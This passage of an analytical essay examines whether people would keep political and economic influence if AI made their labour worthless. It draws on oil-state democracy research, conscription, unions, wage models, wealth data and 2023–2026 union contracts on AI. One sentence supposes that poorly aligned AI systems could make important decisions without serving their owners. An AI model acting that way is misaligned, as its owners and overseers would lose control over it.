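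Ross tested whether fuel exports, as a share of the economy, predicted how democratic a state was five years later. He used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997, each scored from 0 to 10 for democracy. He allowed for the state's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, the club of rich industrial countries. A state as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have.

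The predicted loss was greater in poor countries. When a country of 20 million people discovers enough oil to export $10 billion worth a year, its predicted score falls by 0.93 if income per person was $800 before the discovery, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

Exports of metals and ores had an effect similar to oil's, but exports of food and other farm goods did not. This contrast fits the rentier theory, because farming employs many more people and brings less money directly to the state, but it can't show which of those two differences matters. Taxes seem to explain part of the oil effect. When Ross controlled for the share of revenue that came from taxes on goods, incomes and profits, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17 percent. Controlling for government consumption reduced it by 7 percent, and controlling for military spending reduced it by 6 percent.

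Most of this evidence comes from comparing countries with one another, and oil producers may differ from other countries in ways that Ross's controls missed. Ross reported in a footnote that oil had no significant effect when he used a method that accounts for each country's permanent characteristics.

A badly governed country may fail to develop other industries, so its dependence on oil may be a result of bad government rather than the cause. To address this problem, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, collected data going back as far as 1800 and followed countries through time. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they thought 8 might have become less democratic as a result. In 19, more resource income went with more democracy, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

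Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the link between oil and democracy depends on the period. Before 1918 no country produced $100 worth of oil per person a year, in 2007 prices. Until the late 1960s a handful of international companies took most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced through better contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it.

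Andersen and Ross also objected that following oil states through time leaves out the key comparison with states without oil. Many oil states became a little more democratic after the 1970s, but states without oil changed much more, so oil may still have held the oil states back.

The size of the effect is uncertain. An increase of one standard deviation in oil income, about $2,600 per person, lowers a country's democracy score over five years by an estimated 1 point out of 100 if the turning point is set at 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is set at 1984. Andersen and Ross think these estimates are too low because they average dictatorships, which oil helps to preserve, with democracies, which it mostly does not affect.

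Oil needed few workers in both 1950 and 1980, but it began to protect dictators only when the profits went to governments instead of foreign companies. This timing is hard to explain by labour alone. Who received the money seems to have mattered more than how few workers were needed to earn it.

Smith and Waldner doubt that oil generally hinders democracy, even after 1980. Latin America's oil producers became democratic, the Middle East's stayed autocratic, and those in Africa and Southeast Asia had mixed records. Mexico and Indonesia, both major producers with long-lived authoritarian governments, democratised at the end of the twentieth century. Smith and Waldner attribute nearly all of the apparent effect to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. The small Gulf states may have survived as separate countries only because of their oil, so there are no similar monarchies without oil to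 compare them with. After correcting for this, Smith and Waldner find no evidence that oil hinders democracy, and some evidence that it helped new democracies last.

Oil might help democracy by making the rich less afraid of it. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without. Dunning's explanation is that a government with oil money has less need to tax wealthy people, who then have less to fear from poor voters.

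Oil money probably helped some rulers, especially in the Gulf, survive decades in which other dictatorships fell. But the evidence is too mixed for *The Intelligence Curse* to use it to predict what every government would do with an income that did not depend on its citizens.

### Norway and Kuwait

When Norway began producing oil in 1971, men had been able to vote since 1898 and women since 1913. By 1995 fuel exports were worth 13 percent of its national output, a higher figure than Ross gives for Iran, but it remained a full democracy. Ross saw no harm to democracy from oil in Norway, Britain or the United States. Andersen and Ross report that, in other studies, oil makes dictatorships last longer but has no average effect on countries that are already democratic. Venezuela is one exception. It held competitive elections from 1958, partly thanks to oil money, but its democracy broke down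 after 1999 under Hugo Chávez and his successor, who spent oil revenue on building support.

People in today's democracies would be in Norway's position, since they already have the vote and would have to keep it. The comparison is limited, however, because Norwegian firms still need Norwegian workers and the state still taxes them. Norway shows that democracy can survive a large public income from another source, but not whether it would survive if most people's work were worth nothing.

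Kuwait is closer to that situation. Most employed Kuwaitis work for the government, which pays them out of oil revenue, while foreigners do most of the other work. The emir chooses the government, but male citizens could elect a parliament from 1963, and women could vote from 2005. Parliament could question ministers and block laws. It pressed for more generous pay and benefits, and it held up plans to bring back foreign oil companies. Yet the emir suspended parliament from 1976 to 1981, from 1986 to 1992, and in 2024 for up to four years. For long periods Kuwaitis had real influence over a state that hardly needed their work, but they could not stop their ruler from taking that influence away. Foreign workers, on whom the economy depends, make up most of the population but have never had a vote.

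### Mass armies and what happened when they shrank

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in the 1950s that societies become more equal when rulers need a large part of the population to fight. Sweden's history fits this argument well. It introduced general conscription in 1901, campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle", and most men gained the vote in 1909. Britain's 1918 Act, which let servicemen vote at 19, also fits.

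Wartime need gave people a strong claim to the vote, but governments could still refuse it. Other countries conscripted men for decades without giving them much say. Prussia did so from 1814, and until 1918 it weighted votes by the taxes people paid. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 and had no elected national parliament until 1906. Black Americans served in both world wars while southern states stopped most of their Black residents from voting. Nikolova suggests that women gained the vote around the end of the First World War partly because the war had made male workers scarce. But France lost more men than Britain did, and French women did not get the vote until 1944.

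Britain and the United States kept their voting rights in place after their armed forces shrank. Britain stopped calling up conscripts at the end of 1960 and lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because the government was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later, and its armed forces have fallen from about 3.5 million people in 1968 to about 1.3 million. Neither country has raised its voting age since.

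The material gains from mass service may have been less secure. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue that governments taxed the wealthy most heavily during and after wars of mass mobilisation, when it seemed fair that people who had not fought should pay. This reason for taxing the wealthy became less persuasive as the wars grew more distant, and top tax rates fell steeply from about 1980. Other causes, such as competition between countries for investment, probably contributed.

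All of these governments still depend on soldiers who can refuse orders, even though their armies are smaller. The experience since 1960 therefore shows only that people can keep the vote after their government stops needing millions of soldiers.

### Unions and votes against democracy

Nikolova concluded from the history of the colonies that countries where workers have power are more likely to stay democratic, and suggested that organised labour might protect against populism. Ahlquist and Ntounias (2026), in *Labor Unions Are Not the “Bulwark of Democracy”*, found little sign of this in recent elections.

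Across 34 European countries, neither the share of workers who belong to unions nor the share whose pay unions negotiate correlated with the vote for "anti-establishment" parties, which averaged around 20 percent. Other ways of classifying antidemocratic parties gave similar results. In the 2024 American election, Donald Trump won 55 percent of the major-party vote among union members without a college degree and 54 percent among comparable non-members. In Germany the following year, blue-collar union members voted for the far-right AfD at a higher rate than other blue-collar workers, although union leaders had campaigned against it.

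Ahlquist and Ntounias then looked at 11 countries where elected governments had weakened democracy since 2000, including Hungary, Turkey, India and the United States. They used country experts' yearly judgements of which groups support or oppose those in power. No country had a majority of experts who named unions and the urban working class as important opponents. In Poland and Mexico, a majority named them as supporters.

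One explanation is that many unions now depend on legal privileges, such as automatic collection of dues or a role in running unemployment insurance. A government can take these away, which gives union leaders a reason to cooperate with it. Private-sector union membership in the United States has fallen from about 35 percent of workers in the mid-twentieth century to under 6 percent.

Their study can't show whether unions protected democracy when unions were stronger, and they don't claim that the decline of unions caused the present trouble. Union membership is also a poor guide to the value of labour, because in the bargaining model unions raise the workers' share of the surplus (s), while machines that replace workers lower the surplus itself. Even so, if workers' organised strength had been the main thing keeping democracies safe, the study should have found some difference between strongly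 and weakly unionised countries.

Ahlquist and Ntounias cite South Korea as a contrasting case. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, the country's more militant union federation called a general strike within hours. But parliament had already voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, less than three hours after he declared it, and many of the soldiers he had sent there were reluctant to use force. Although the strike added to the pressure on Yoon, the vote and the soldiers' reluctance stopped him that night.

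### Elections that continue but matter less

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, expects Americans to keep the vote even if AI does nearly all the work, but she worries that the vote would stop mattering. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025, she described a country in which parties use biased AI systems from large technology companies to help select their candidates. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the best state payments. Voters accept this because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people believe.

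Hadshar's main reason is that people would have nothing left to withhold. She says nobody can take a person's labour away, but slaveholders did. Her stronger point is that anyone who wants to run a huge company or launch a coup now needs many people to cooperate, and AI could remove that need.

Qureshi doubted that people would give up political power that earlier generations had spent decades winning, unless somebody seized it by force. An unemployed majority could still elect a government that taxed or restricted AI companies. Hadshar conceded part of this, saying that the majority might become more powerful than ever if AI tools made it easier for large numbers of people to coordinate.

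Pensioners offer some evidence on whether votes work without economic leverage. They are the largest group of voters in rich democracies whose work nobody depends on, and they cannot strike. Yet since 2011 British governments have had a policy of raising the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5 percent, while they froze most working-age benefits for four years from 2016. Older people vote at higher rates, and politicians of all parties are afraid of losing their votes. But pensioners have advantages that a permanently jobless population might lack. They paid taxes when they were working, younger voters expect to grow old themselves, and taxes on people who still have jobs fund their pensions.

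In established democracies, people have usually kept the vote when rulers came to need them less, and voters without economic leverage can still use it to get money. These findings support Qureshi, but they are also consistent with Hadshar's scenario, which includes elections and generous payments. Pensioners and Kuwaiti citizens mostly won income. There is much less evidence that people whose work nobody needs can use their votes to control a powerful industry. Norway's parliament imposed strict terms on foreign oil companies in the 1970s, but its voters were also the country's workforce.

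Still, for Hadshar's outcome to occur, labour would have to lose its value and the owners of AI would also have to gain control over who stands for election and what voters believe. They could attempt to gain that control while everybody still had a job. Black voters in Louisiana and the citizens of Kuwait lost their influence when people who controlled the police or the army took it away and nobody stronger objected. If AI replaced soldiers and police, rulers would no longer have to worry that their forces might disobey, and that seems a greater danger to the vote than unemployment.

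## Income, ownership and spending if wages fall

Wages are most people's main income, but they also get money from what they own and influence firms by what they buy. How well ownership and spending could replace wages matters only if labour loses its value, which had not happened on a large scale by late 2026.

### What labour was worth in late 2026

American employers still wanted almost everyone who was looking for work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. But the workforce had shrunk by a million over the year, and one economist he quotes thinks firms were running out of people to hire.

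Pay looks weaker, with average hourly wages up 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which includes benefits in pay, reports that hourly pay rose 1.0 percent after inflation in the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose 2.1 percent. Comparing these two figures risks the same mistake that exaggerated Engels' pause, because only the pay figure is adjusted using consumer prices. The labour share, which avoids this problem, was 53.0 percent of business output, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

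Most of that decline came before AI could have caused it. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the share was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. An economist cited in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) says the recent productivity gains also predate AI.

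The clearest sign that AI is affecting employment is among young workers. Using payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no economy-wide job losses in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with their peers' employment in less exposed work. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The paper's 2025 version found that employers had adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people rather than by paying them less.

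Edlich and Slok report the reverse in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026). In their data, real pay in highly exposed occupations fell behind by 6.7 percent after 2023, with no effect on employment. This result is weak because only 11 of their 321 occupations counted as highly exposed. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Ben Zipperer doubt that the evidence yet shows an effect on pay, according to *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), 凤凰网科技's Chinese summary of a CNBC article.

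The same summary describes a comparison by David Autor and Neil Thompson that shows why pay and employment can move in opposite directions. Over 40 years, the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell by 32 percent while their pay rose by 39 percent. The number of inventory clerks rose by 175 percent while their pay fell by 13 percent. Computers took over the routine part of the accounting clerks' work, leaving them the harder part, but took over the skilled part of the inventory clerks' work, so many more people could do that job.

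Young people shut out of exposed occupations also seem to have found something else to do. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. In terms of the bargaining model, AI may have lowered the employer's gain from hiring (v) in some entry-level jobs, but most workers still had their other options (b).

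### How wages could rise and then collapse

Healthy wages today are weak evidence of what would happen if AI came to do nearly everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy made up of many small tasks. Machines can do the simpler tasks, only people can do the rest, and doing more of one task can't easily make up for a shortage of another.

Let a be the fraction of tasks that machines can do and K the amount of machinery per worker. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, output per worker and the wage are

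output = 0.5 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²)

wage = 2 × output² × (1 − a)²

These formulas hold as long as a is less than K/(K + 1), which is machinery's share of the combined workforce of people and machines. Beyond that point there are too few machines to do all the tasks they could do. Some people then have to do work that a machine could do, and they earn the same as a machine, 0.5.

The first row below is Korinek and Suh's starting point. The later rows are invented, but they use the same formulas.

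| Tasks machines can do | Machinery per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 4.6 | 2.1 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 75% | 12 | 4.6 | 2.61 | 57% |
| 90% | 15 | 7.8 | 1.22 | 16% |
| 95% | 17 | 9.0 | 0.50 | 6% |

Wages nearly double at first because machines multiply quickly and the number of workers available for the remaining tasks limits output. By the third row, all workers are crowding into the last tenth of the tasks, and the wage has fallen below its starting level. Output rises throughout, so a country could have record growth and record wages shortly before wages collapsed.

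In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages depend heavily on the speed of automation. If automation continues at roughly its historical pace, wages rise forever. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before that point. If machines get there in five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth simulation, AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse there too, then begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. This recovery resembles the one in Allen's model of industrial Britain, and it happens only because some work still needs people.

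Korinek and Suh also consider limits that their main simulations leave out. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages eventually fall even under slow automation. Wages can keep growing after machines can do everything if society reserves enough jobs for humans, such as judge and priest.

### Why an industry could change suddenly

Workers in a particular industry might also get little warning from national averages. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) distinguishes an AI system's skill at tasks from its ability to coordinate with others. Coordination limits how large a firm can usefully grow, because people in big organisations spend more of their time in meetings and lose information when they hand work over.

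The example has twelve specialists, six coders and six writers, and two coordinators, who are poor at coding and writing but help everyone else work together. Firms can also run copies of an AI agent at a cost of 1 each. In the first case, the AI gets better at coding and writing but stays slightly worse than the human coordinators at coordinating. A firm that mixes people and AI then gradually cuts its specialists from the equivalent of about four and a half to none.

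If the AI's coordination improves instead, all twelve specialists at first keep their jobs, in firms that employ only people. When firms made up entirely of AI become cheaper, all twelve lose their jobs at once. Until then they earn more than they could elsewhere, so they get no warning from their pay. A strike wouldn't help them, because the competing firms have no human staff to join it.

The sudden loss depends partly on how much income people can get without a job. In this version, people who stop working have an income worth 1. When Imas and colleagues set that income at 0.25, specialists keep working even alongside AI that is better than them at everything, but for much lower pay. A generous state payment could therefore replace badly paid work with unemployment, since fewer people would need to accept such work.

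Imas and colleagues present these as scenarios, not forecasts, and they think current AI agents coordinate poorly. They cite Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. If they are right, the small effect of AI on employment so far is weak evidence that later effects will be small or gradual.

### What a household would receive without wages

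In Korinek and Suh's model, a single representative household does all the work and owns all the machines, so it gets richer even as its wages collapse. Tom Davidson makes a related objection to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI systems earn no wages, everything they produce is income for the people who own them. If they did earn wages, owners could copy them so easily that competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them. If that failed, governments could tax AI's earnings at more than 50 percent and give the money to people. Davidson therefore expects economic power to become concentrated among a few people rather than be lost by humans altogether.

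His reasoning about the total is sound as long as AI systems act for their owners, but the effect on most people depends on how wealth is distributed. In 2025, the poorer half of American households held about 2.5 percent of household wealth and the richest tenth held about two-thirds, according to the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts.

US national income is roughly $26 trillion a year, or about $190,000 for each of some 135 million households. Suppose AI did all the work, national income stayed the same, and every dollar of wealth earned the same return. The bottom half of households by wealth would then get 2.5 percent of the income, matching their share of wealth. Each would receive about $9,500 a year on average, one-twentieth of the average for all households.

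Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) gives average pay of $38.10 an hour and an average week of 34.4 hours, or about $68,000 a year. Someone working the same hours at half that rate would earn about $34,000.

Even $9,500 is probably too high, because much of the bottom half's wealth consists of homes and cars, which would not earn a share of AI's profits. These households own only about 1 percent of company shares, so if income followed share ownership, they would get about $3,800 each.

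Now let the government tax all this income at a rate t and pay the proceeds out equally. A household in the bottom half then receives

$190,000 × (0.05 × (1 − t) + t)

| Tax rate | Income of a household in the bottom half | Bottom half's share of all income |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9,500 | 2.5% |
| 14% | $34,800 | 9% |
| 33% | $69,100 | 18% |
| 50% | $99,800 | 26% |

A tax of 14 percent would replace the wages of the lower-paid worker, and one of 33 percent would replace average pay. Actual rates would have to be higher, because the government would still need money for schools, health care and defence, and it could no longer raise any of it by taxing wages.

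Growth would also help. If national income became 3.6 times as large, the untaxed household would get $34,000 a year from what it already owned. That would take less than eight years at 18 percent a year, the long-run growth rate in Korinek and Suh's scenarios of full automation. But a household with $9,500 a year and rent to pay would probably have sold whatever it owned long before then.

Keeping people out of poverty would therefore be affordable, and Davidson is right that a fall in wages need not make humanity poorer. But the payments would depend on whether people could still get governments to make them, and even with the 50 percent tax, the same people would still own the AI companies and decide what they build. Giving households voting shares would change that, although small shareholders rarely control large firms today.

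### Landowners, kings and the new source of wealth

David Duvenaud doubts that ownership would protect even the rich for long. He told Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet mostly did not share in the new wealth from industry. He believes they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Kings went from absolute power to being figureheads. He thinks the humans who formally own a vast machine economy might find their property rights ignored, although he calls this one of the "fuzzier parts" of his argument.

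Landowners became considerably richer between 1770 and 1860, even though the share of national income going to rents more than halved. Crafts's estimates imply that total output grew about 4.7 times over those 90 years, so rents would have bought over 80 percent more goods and services in 1860 than in 1770.

Many landowners also took a direct part in industry. Owners of land with coal under it collected a royalty on each ton, the Marquess of Bute built docks at Cardiff, and aristocratic families with land in London grew very rich as the city expanded. The historian W. D. Rubinstein studied the estates that wealthy people left at death and concluded in *Men of Property* (1981) that more than half of Britain's richest men were landowners until about 1880.

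The serious losses came after that, and cheap grain caused many of them. Railways and steamships brought wheat from the American prairies. The price of wheat in Britain more than halved between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s, and farm rents fell by roughly a quarter. David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) dates the decline from the 1880s, more than a century after the first water-powered cotton mills opened.

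Landowners held on to political office for longer still. They and their relatives held most seats in the Commons until about the 1880s. Aristocrats made up about half of the cabinet ministers of 1886–1916 and about a quarter of those over the next two decades, by W. L. Guttsman's count in *The British Political Elite* (1963). Lord Salisbury, a marquess with large estates, was prime minister until 1902. The House of Lords could veto most laws until 1911.

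English kings lost most of their power before industrialisation, so their decline is not evidence about whether owners lose out to a new technology. Parliament defeated Charles I in the 1640s and replaced James II in 1689. Kings needed money for wars, and Parliament controlled the taxes. In 1760 George III exchanged the income from the Crown's lands for a fixed yearly payment. This history does fit the claim that rulers share power with people whose money they need. A ruler with a large income from AI would depend much less on other people's money than Charles I did.

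The landowners' decline supports Davidson more than Duvenaud. They lost influence to other people, who could own mills and mines, vote, and sit in Parliament. AI systems can do none of these things under present law. The closest modern equivalent would be the owners of older assets, such as offices or shops, losing influence to the owners of AI companies. For humans as a whole to lose influence, AI systems would have to gain legal rights or make the important decisions without serving their owners' interests. Davidson accepts that the second could happen if the systems are not well aligned, meaning they do not reliably pursue what their users want.

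Duvenaud could reply that an AI economy would move much faster. At 18 percent a year, output would grow 4.7 times in less than ten years instead of 90. The landowners had several generations to buy railway shares, marry into industrial families and gradually give up power in Parliament. They also started with most of the country's wealth, whereas the bottom half of American households would start with 2.5 percent.

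### What buyers could steer

People who have money but no political power can still choose what to buy. Davidson argues that human buyers could keep control of culture even if AI produced most of it, because producers would have to make what people wanted.

Britons without votes tried to influence politics through their spending in 1791, after the Commons rejected a motion to abolish the slave trade by 163 votes to 88. A pamphlet by William Fox urged readers to stop buying sugar and rum from the West Indies, where enslaved people produced them. Fox calculated that a family that used five pounds of sugar a week could save one person from slavery or death by giving it up for 21 months. Women were prominent in the campaign, since they could not vote but usually managed the household's shopping. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people gave up West Indian sugar, which would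 be about 3 percent of the population.

Some grocers reported that their sales had dropped sharply, and merchants began to advertise Indian sugar as the produce of free labour. But the boycott probably did the planters little financial harm. In August 1791 enslaved people rose against their owners in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, which was then the world's largest sugar producer. Supplies fell, so British planters could sell their sugar for more.

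The boycott seems to have worked better at recruiting supporters, and buyers helped to bring the slave trade before Parliament. In 1792 campaigners sent Parliament 519 petitions against the trade, and the Commons voted by 230 to 85 to end it gradually. But the Lords delayed the measure, war with France made reformers look disloyal, and the trade did not end until Parliament banned it in 1807.

Ordinary shopping probably did more to steer technology. In the early eighteenth century Parliament banned most printed cotton cloth to protect the makers of wool and silk. People still wanted light, colourful, washable cloth, which gave Lancashire manufacturers a reason to look for cheaper ways to spin cotton. Buyers influenced which goods inventors worked on, but they had no say in how the machines affected spinners and weavers, and most had no way of knowing.

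People's influence through spending also depends on how much money they have. On the figures above, the bottom half would have 2.5 percent of income without a tax-funded payment and 26 percent with one funded by the 50 percent tax. A fast-growing AI economy would also reduce the influence of consumers as a whole, because firms would sell a larger share of their output to one another. Korinek and Suh's formula for long-run saving, with the values from their simulations, implies that a fully automated economy would invest 56 percent of its output and leave 44 percent for people to consume, compared with the roughly two-thirds that American consumers buy now.

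If everybody saved at the same rate, the bottom half would buy about 1 percent of what such an economy produced without the 50 percent tax, and about 12 percent with it. Without the tax, a boycott by all of them would hardly affect the economy. With it, firms that sold to the public would have to take a boycott seriously, but a company that sold computing power to other companies or to the army would not.

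## What has changed the course of AI so far

By early December 2026, unions and laws had changed how some employers use AI. People outside the companies' management had found it harder to influence which AI systems companies build and release, and governments had done more there than workers or voters. The main attempts were:

| Who acted | Lever | What changed | Did it depend on scarce labour? |
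|---|---|---|---|
| **Use at work** | | | |
| US film and television writers, 2023 | Strike | Studios cannot count AI as a writer | Yes |
| US actors, 2026 | Contract talks without a strike | Limits on AI-generated performers | Partly |
| US dockworkers, 2024–2025 | Strike, plus support from Donald Trump | No full automation, and new jobs alongside some cranes | Yes |
| German works councils | Legal rights | Fewer job losses and more training when robots arrive | No |
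| **Building and release** | | | |
| OpenAI staff, 2023 | Threat to resign | The company took back its chief executive | Yes |
| Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | Resignations and dissent | More public attention, but no confirmed change to a model | Partly |
| US government, June 2026 | Export controls | Anthropic withdrew two models for 19 days | No |
| European Commission, since August 2026 | Fines and limits on sales | Questions to companies so far | No |
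| A Chilean court, 2024 | Environmental law | Google redesigned a data centre | No |
| Nonprofits and California, November 2026 | Lawsuits | Nothing yet | No |

### From the writers' strike to the contracts of 2026

American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023. ChatGPT had appeared less than six months before the strike began, and no studio could yet have replaced its writers with AI. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2023), the studios agreed that AI could not count as a "writer" and that most series would employ at least three senior writers. Studios could still use AI, but they could not use an AI draft as a reason to cut a writer's credit or fee, so such drafts would save them less money.

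The next contract, which took effect in May 2026, added little on AI. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, it keeps the 2023 terms and adds a requirement that companies tell the union when they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence and any payment, but it cannot block the licence or insist on payment. The union had put most of its effort into rescuing its health fund, which was short of money partly because the industry had fewer jobs. Most minimum rates rise by only 1.5 percent in the first year. Members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the Writers Guild of America East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026).

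The actors won more detailed terms. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes rules for "synthetics", AI-generated figures that look like human performers but do not copy an identifiable person. Studios declare that they do not intend to put one in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must also show that it does more than a digital replica (an AI copy of a real performer) could. If a studio breaks these rules, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the wage an actor would have earned. Nobody yet knows how arbitrators will interpret "significant additional value", so it is too early to say how much work the rule will protect.

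Another clause stops studios from using an actor's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. In the bargaining model, a usable replica is a machine that reduces what the employer loses when the worker leaves (v). Without this clause, studios could have kept filming with copies of the strikers, and the actors would have lost much of their bargaining power even though their work was as popular as ever.

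The actors got these terms without striking. Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, reports that a walkout never seemed likely, and that over 90 percent of voters approved the deal on a turnout of about 19 percent. The memory of the 2023 strikes probably helped the union, and studios that still expected to hire people may have seen the AI terms as a small concession. The actors did less well on pay than before. Minimum rates rise 3 percent a year, compared with 7 percent in the first year of the 2023 contract, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*.

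Both contracts last four years instead of the usual three. The studios wanted the extra year for stability, and the actors' union agreed once the studios offered enough in return, according to the union's magazine (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026). The unions have therefore put off their next good opportunity to strike until 2030, when AI may be a much better substitute for their members.

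### Dockworkers and semi-automated cranes

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts had a stronger position than the writers or actors, because a small number of them handle a large share of the country's trade. Their three-day strike in October 2024 halted about half of American container trade, and the backlog took weeks to clear, according to Transport Topics' *Port Strike Averted as Dockworkers Ratify New Contract*. The employers soon agreed to raise pay by 62 percent over six years. Fortune (2025) reports that this raises the top union rate from $39 to $63 an hour, and that nearly 99 percent of voting members approved the final contract in February 2025.

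Automation took longer to settle. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* sets out the terms the two sides reached in January 2025. Employers still may not introduce equipment "devoid of human interaction", and if the union objects to other new technology, an arbitrator decides. Employers can keep adding semi-automated cranes, which move by themselves for part of their path. At one terminal in New Jersey, workers lift and place containers by video link, so the employer can assign several cranes to each worker. The union won one new job for each semi-automated crane, including those already in use. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 cranes to its 116, which would mean 36 more jobs under this rule, but the port would still need fewer workers than with ordinary cranes.

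The dockworkers kept some of the jobs around the machines and a share of the gains, as the cotton spinners had with the self-acting mule. According to Labor Notes, port employers want automation partly to make strikes less effective. The mill owners of the 1820s had a similar motive.

The strike may not fully explain the agreement. Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly backed the dockworkers against automation, and the union's president gave him "full credit" for the agreement. On the West Coast, some terminals already use fully autonomous cranes under an agreement with a different dockworkers' union. Dockworkers there also control an important part of American trade, so a powerful position does not determine what workers will use it for.

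### Software that manages people

Employers also use AI to assign work, monitor staff and judge their performance, which researchers call algorithmic management. Equitable Growth's *Research shows unions dampen support for right-wing populism* describes agreements that a German telecommunications union negotiated on these uses. The agreements restrict managers' access to data on individual workers' performance and require management to consult before it buys new AI systems. They also require the company to cut subcontracted work before its own employees' jobs if automation reduces the need for labour. This last rule protects union members partly at the expense of the subcontractors' workers, much as the mule spinners protected themselves at their assistants' expense.

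Similar terms cover few Americans. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports a survey in which about 38 percent of union members said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance. The most common provision required the employer to tell workers about the software. Union contracts cover only about 10 percent of American workers, so roughly 4 percent of the workforce has any such protection.

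Laws can protect people who have no union. An EU directive that member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026 requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone who works through a platform, such as a delivery rider. Companies can replace most riders within days, so a shortage of labour does not explain this right. Congress has done much less for American workers. In Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026), Lauren McFerran, who leads the technology institute of the main American union federation, calls federal progress "baby steps" and blames the companies' lobbying budgets. Her institute supports several bills, including a No Robot Bosses Act.

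### Does worker representation change the technology?

The best evidence on this question comes from industrial robots. In Germany, employees in plants with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. Employers must consult it about new technology, and if it objects to a dismissal, they need a labour court to overrule it. *Organized Labor Versus Robots* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) compares production workers in plants that bought their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with similar workers in plants that bought none.

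The arrival of robots made production workers about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs in workplaces with a works council, but not in those without one. Works councils also seem to have prevented pay cuts for people doing routine manual work, who earned about 3.5 percent more as a result.

Findeisen and colleagues then separated plants by how hard it was to hire replacements. Works councils protected jobs only where replacements were easy to find, because employers kept hard-to-replace workers with or without a council. A legal right therefore helped most where workers had little bargaining power of their own. This is strong evidence against the idea that people can influence the use of technology only while their labour is scarce. Still, a works council exists only while a plant has employees to elect it, so it could not protect people whom a fully automated firm never hired.

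Works councils may have influenced which robots employers bought, though they did not reduce the number. In plants with a council, the share of robots that work behind a safety fence was 17 percentage points higher. Such robots tend to be more productive than the cheaper kinds that work beside people. The share of workers in training was 5 points higher in plants with a council before the robots arrived, and about 15 points higher while they were arriving. A firm that finds it hard to dismiss people has a reason to buy only machines that raise output substantially, and to retrain its existing workers. But these comparisons cover fewer than 300 plants, and Findeisen and colleagues do not claim that works councils caused the differences.

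Evidence from other countries is broadly similar. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) found that among more than 20,000 European workplaces, those with employee representatives used more robots and advanced digital tools. In Italy, workers have the right to elect representatives only in firms with more than 15 employees, so the paper also compared firms just above and just below that size. Representation made firms about 6 percentage points more likely to buy advanced digital tools but had no clear effect on purchases of robots.

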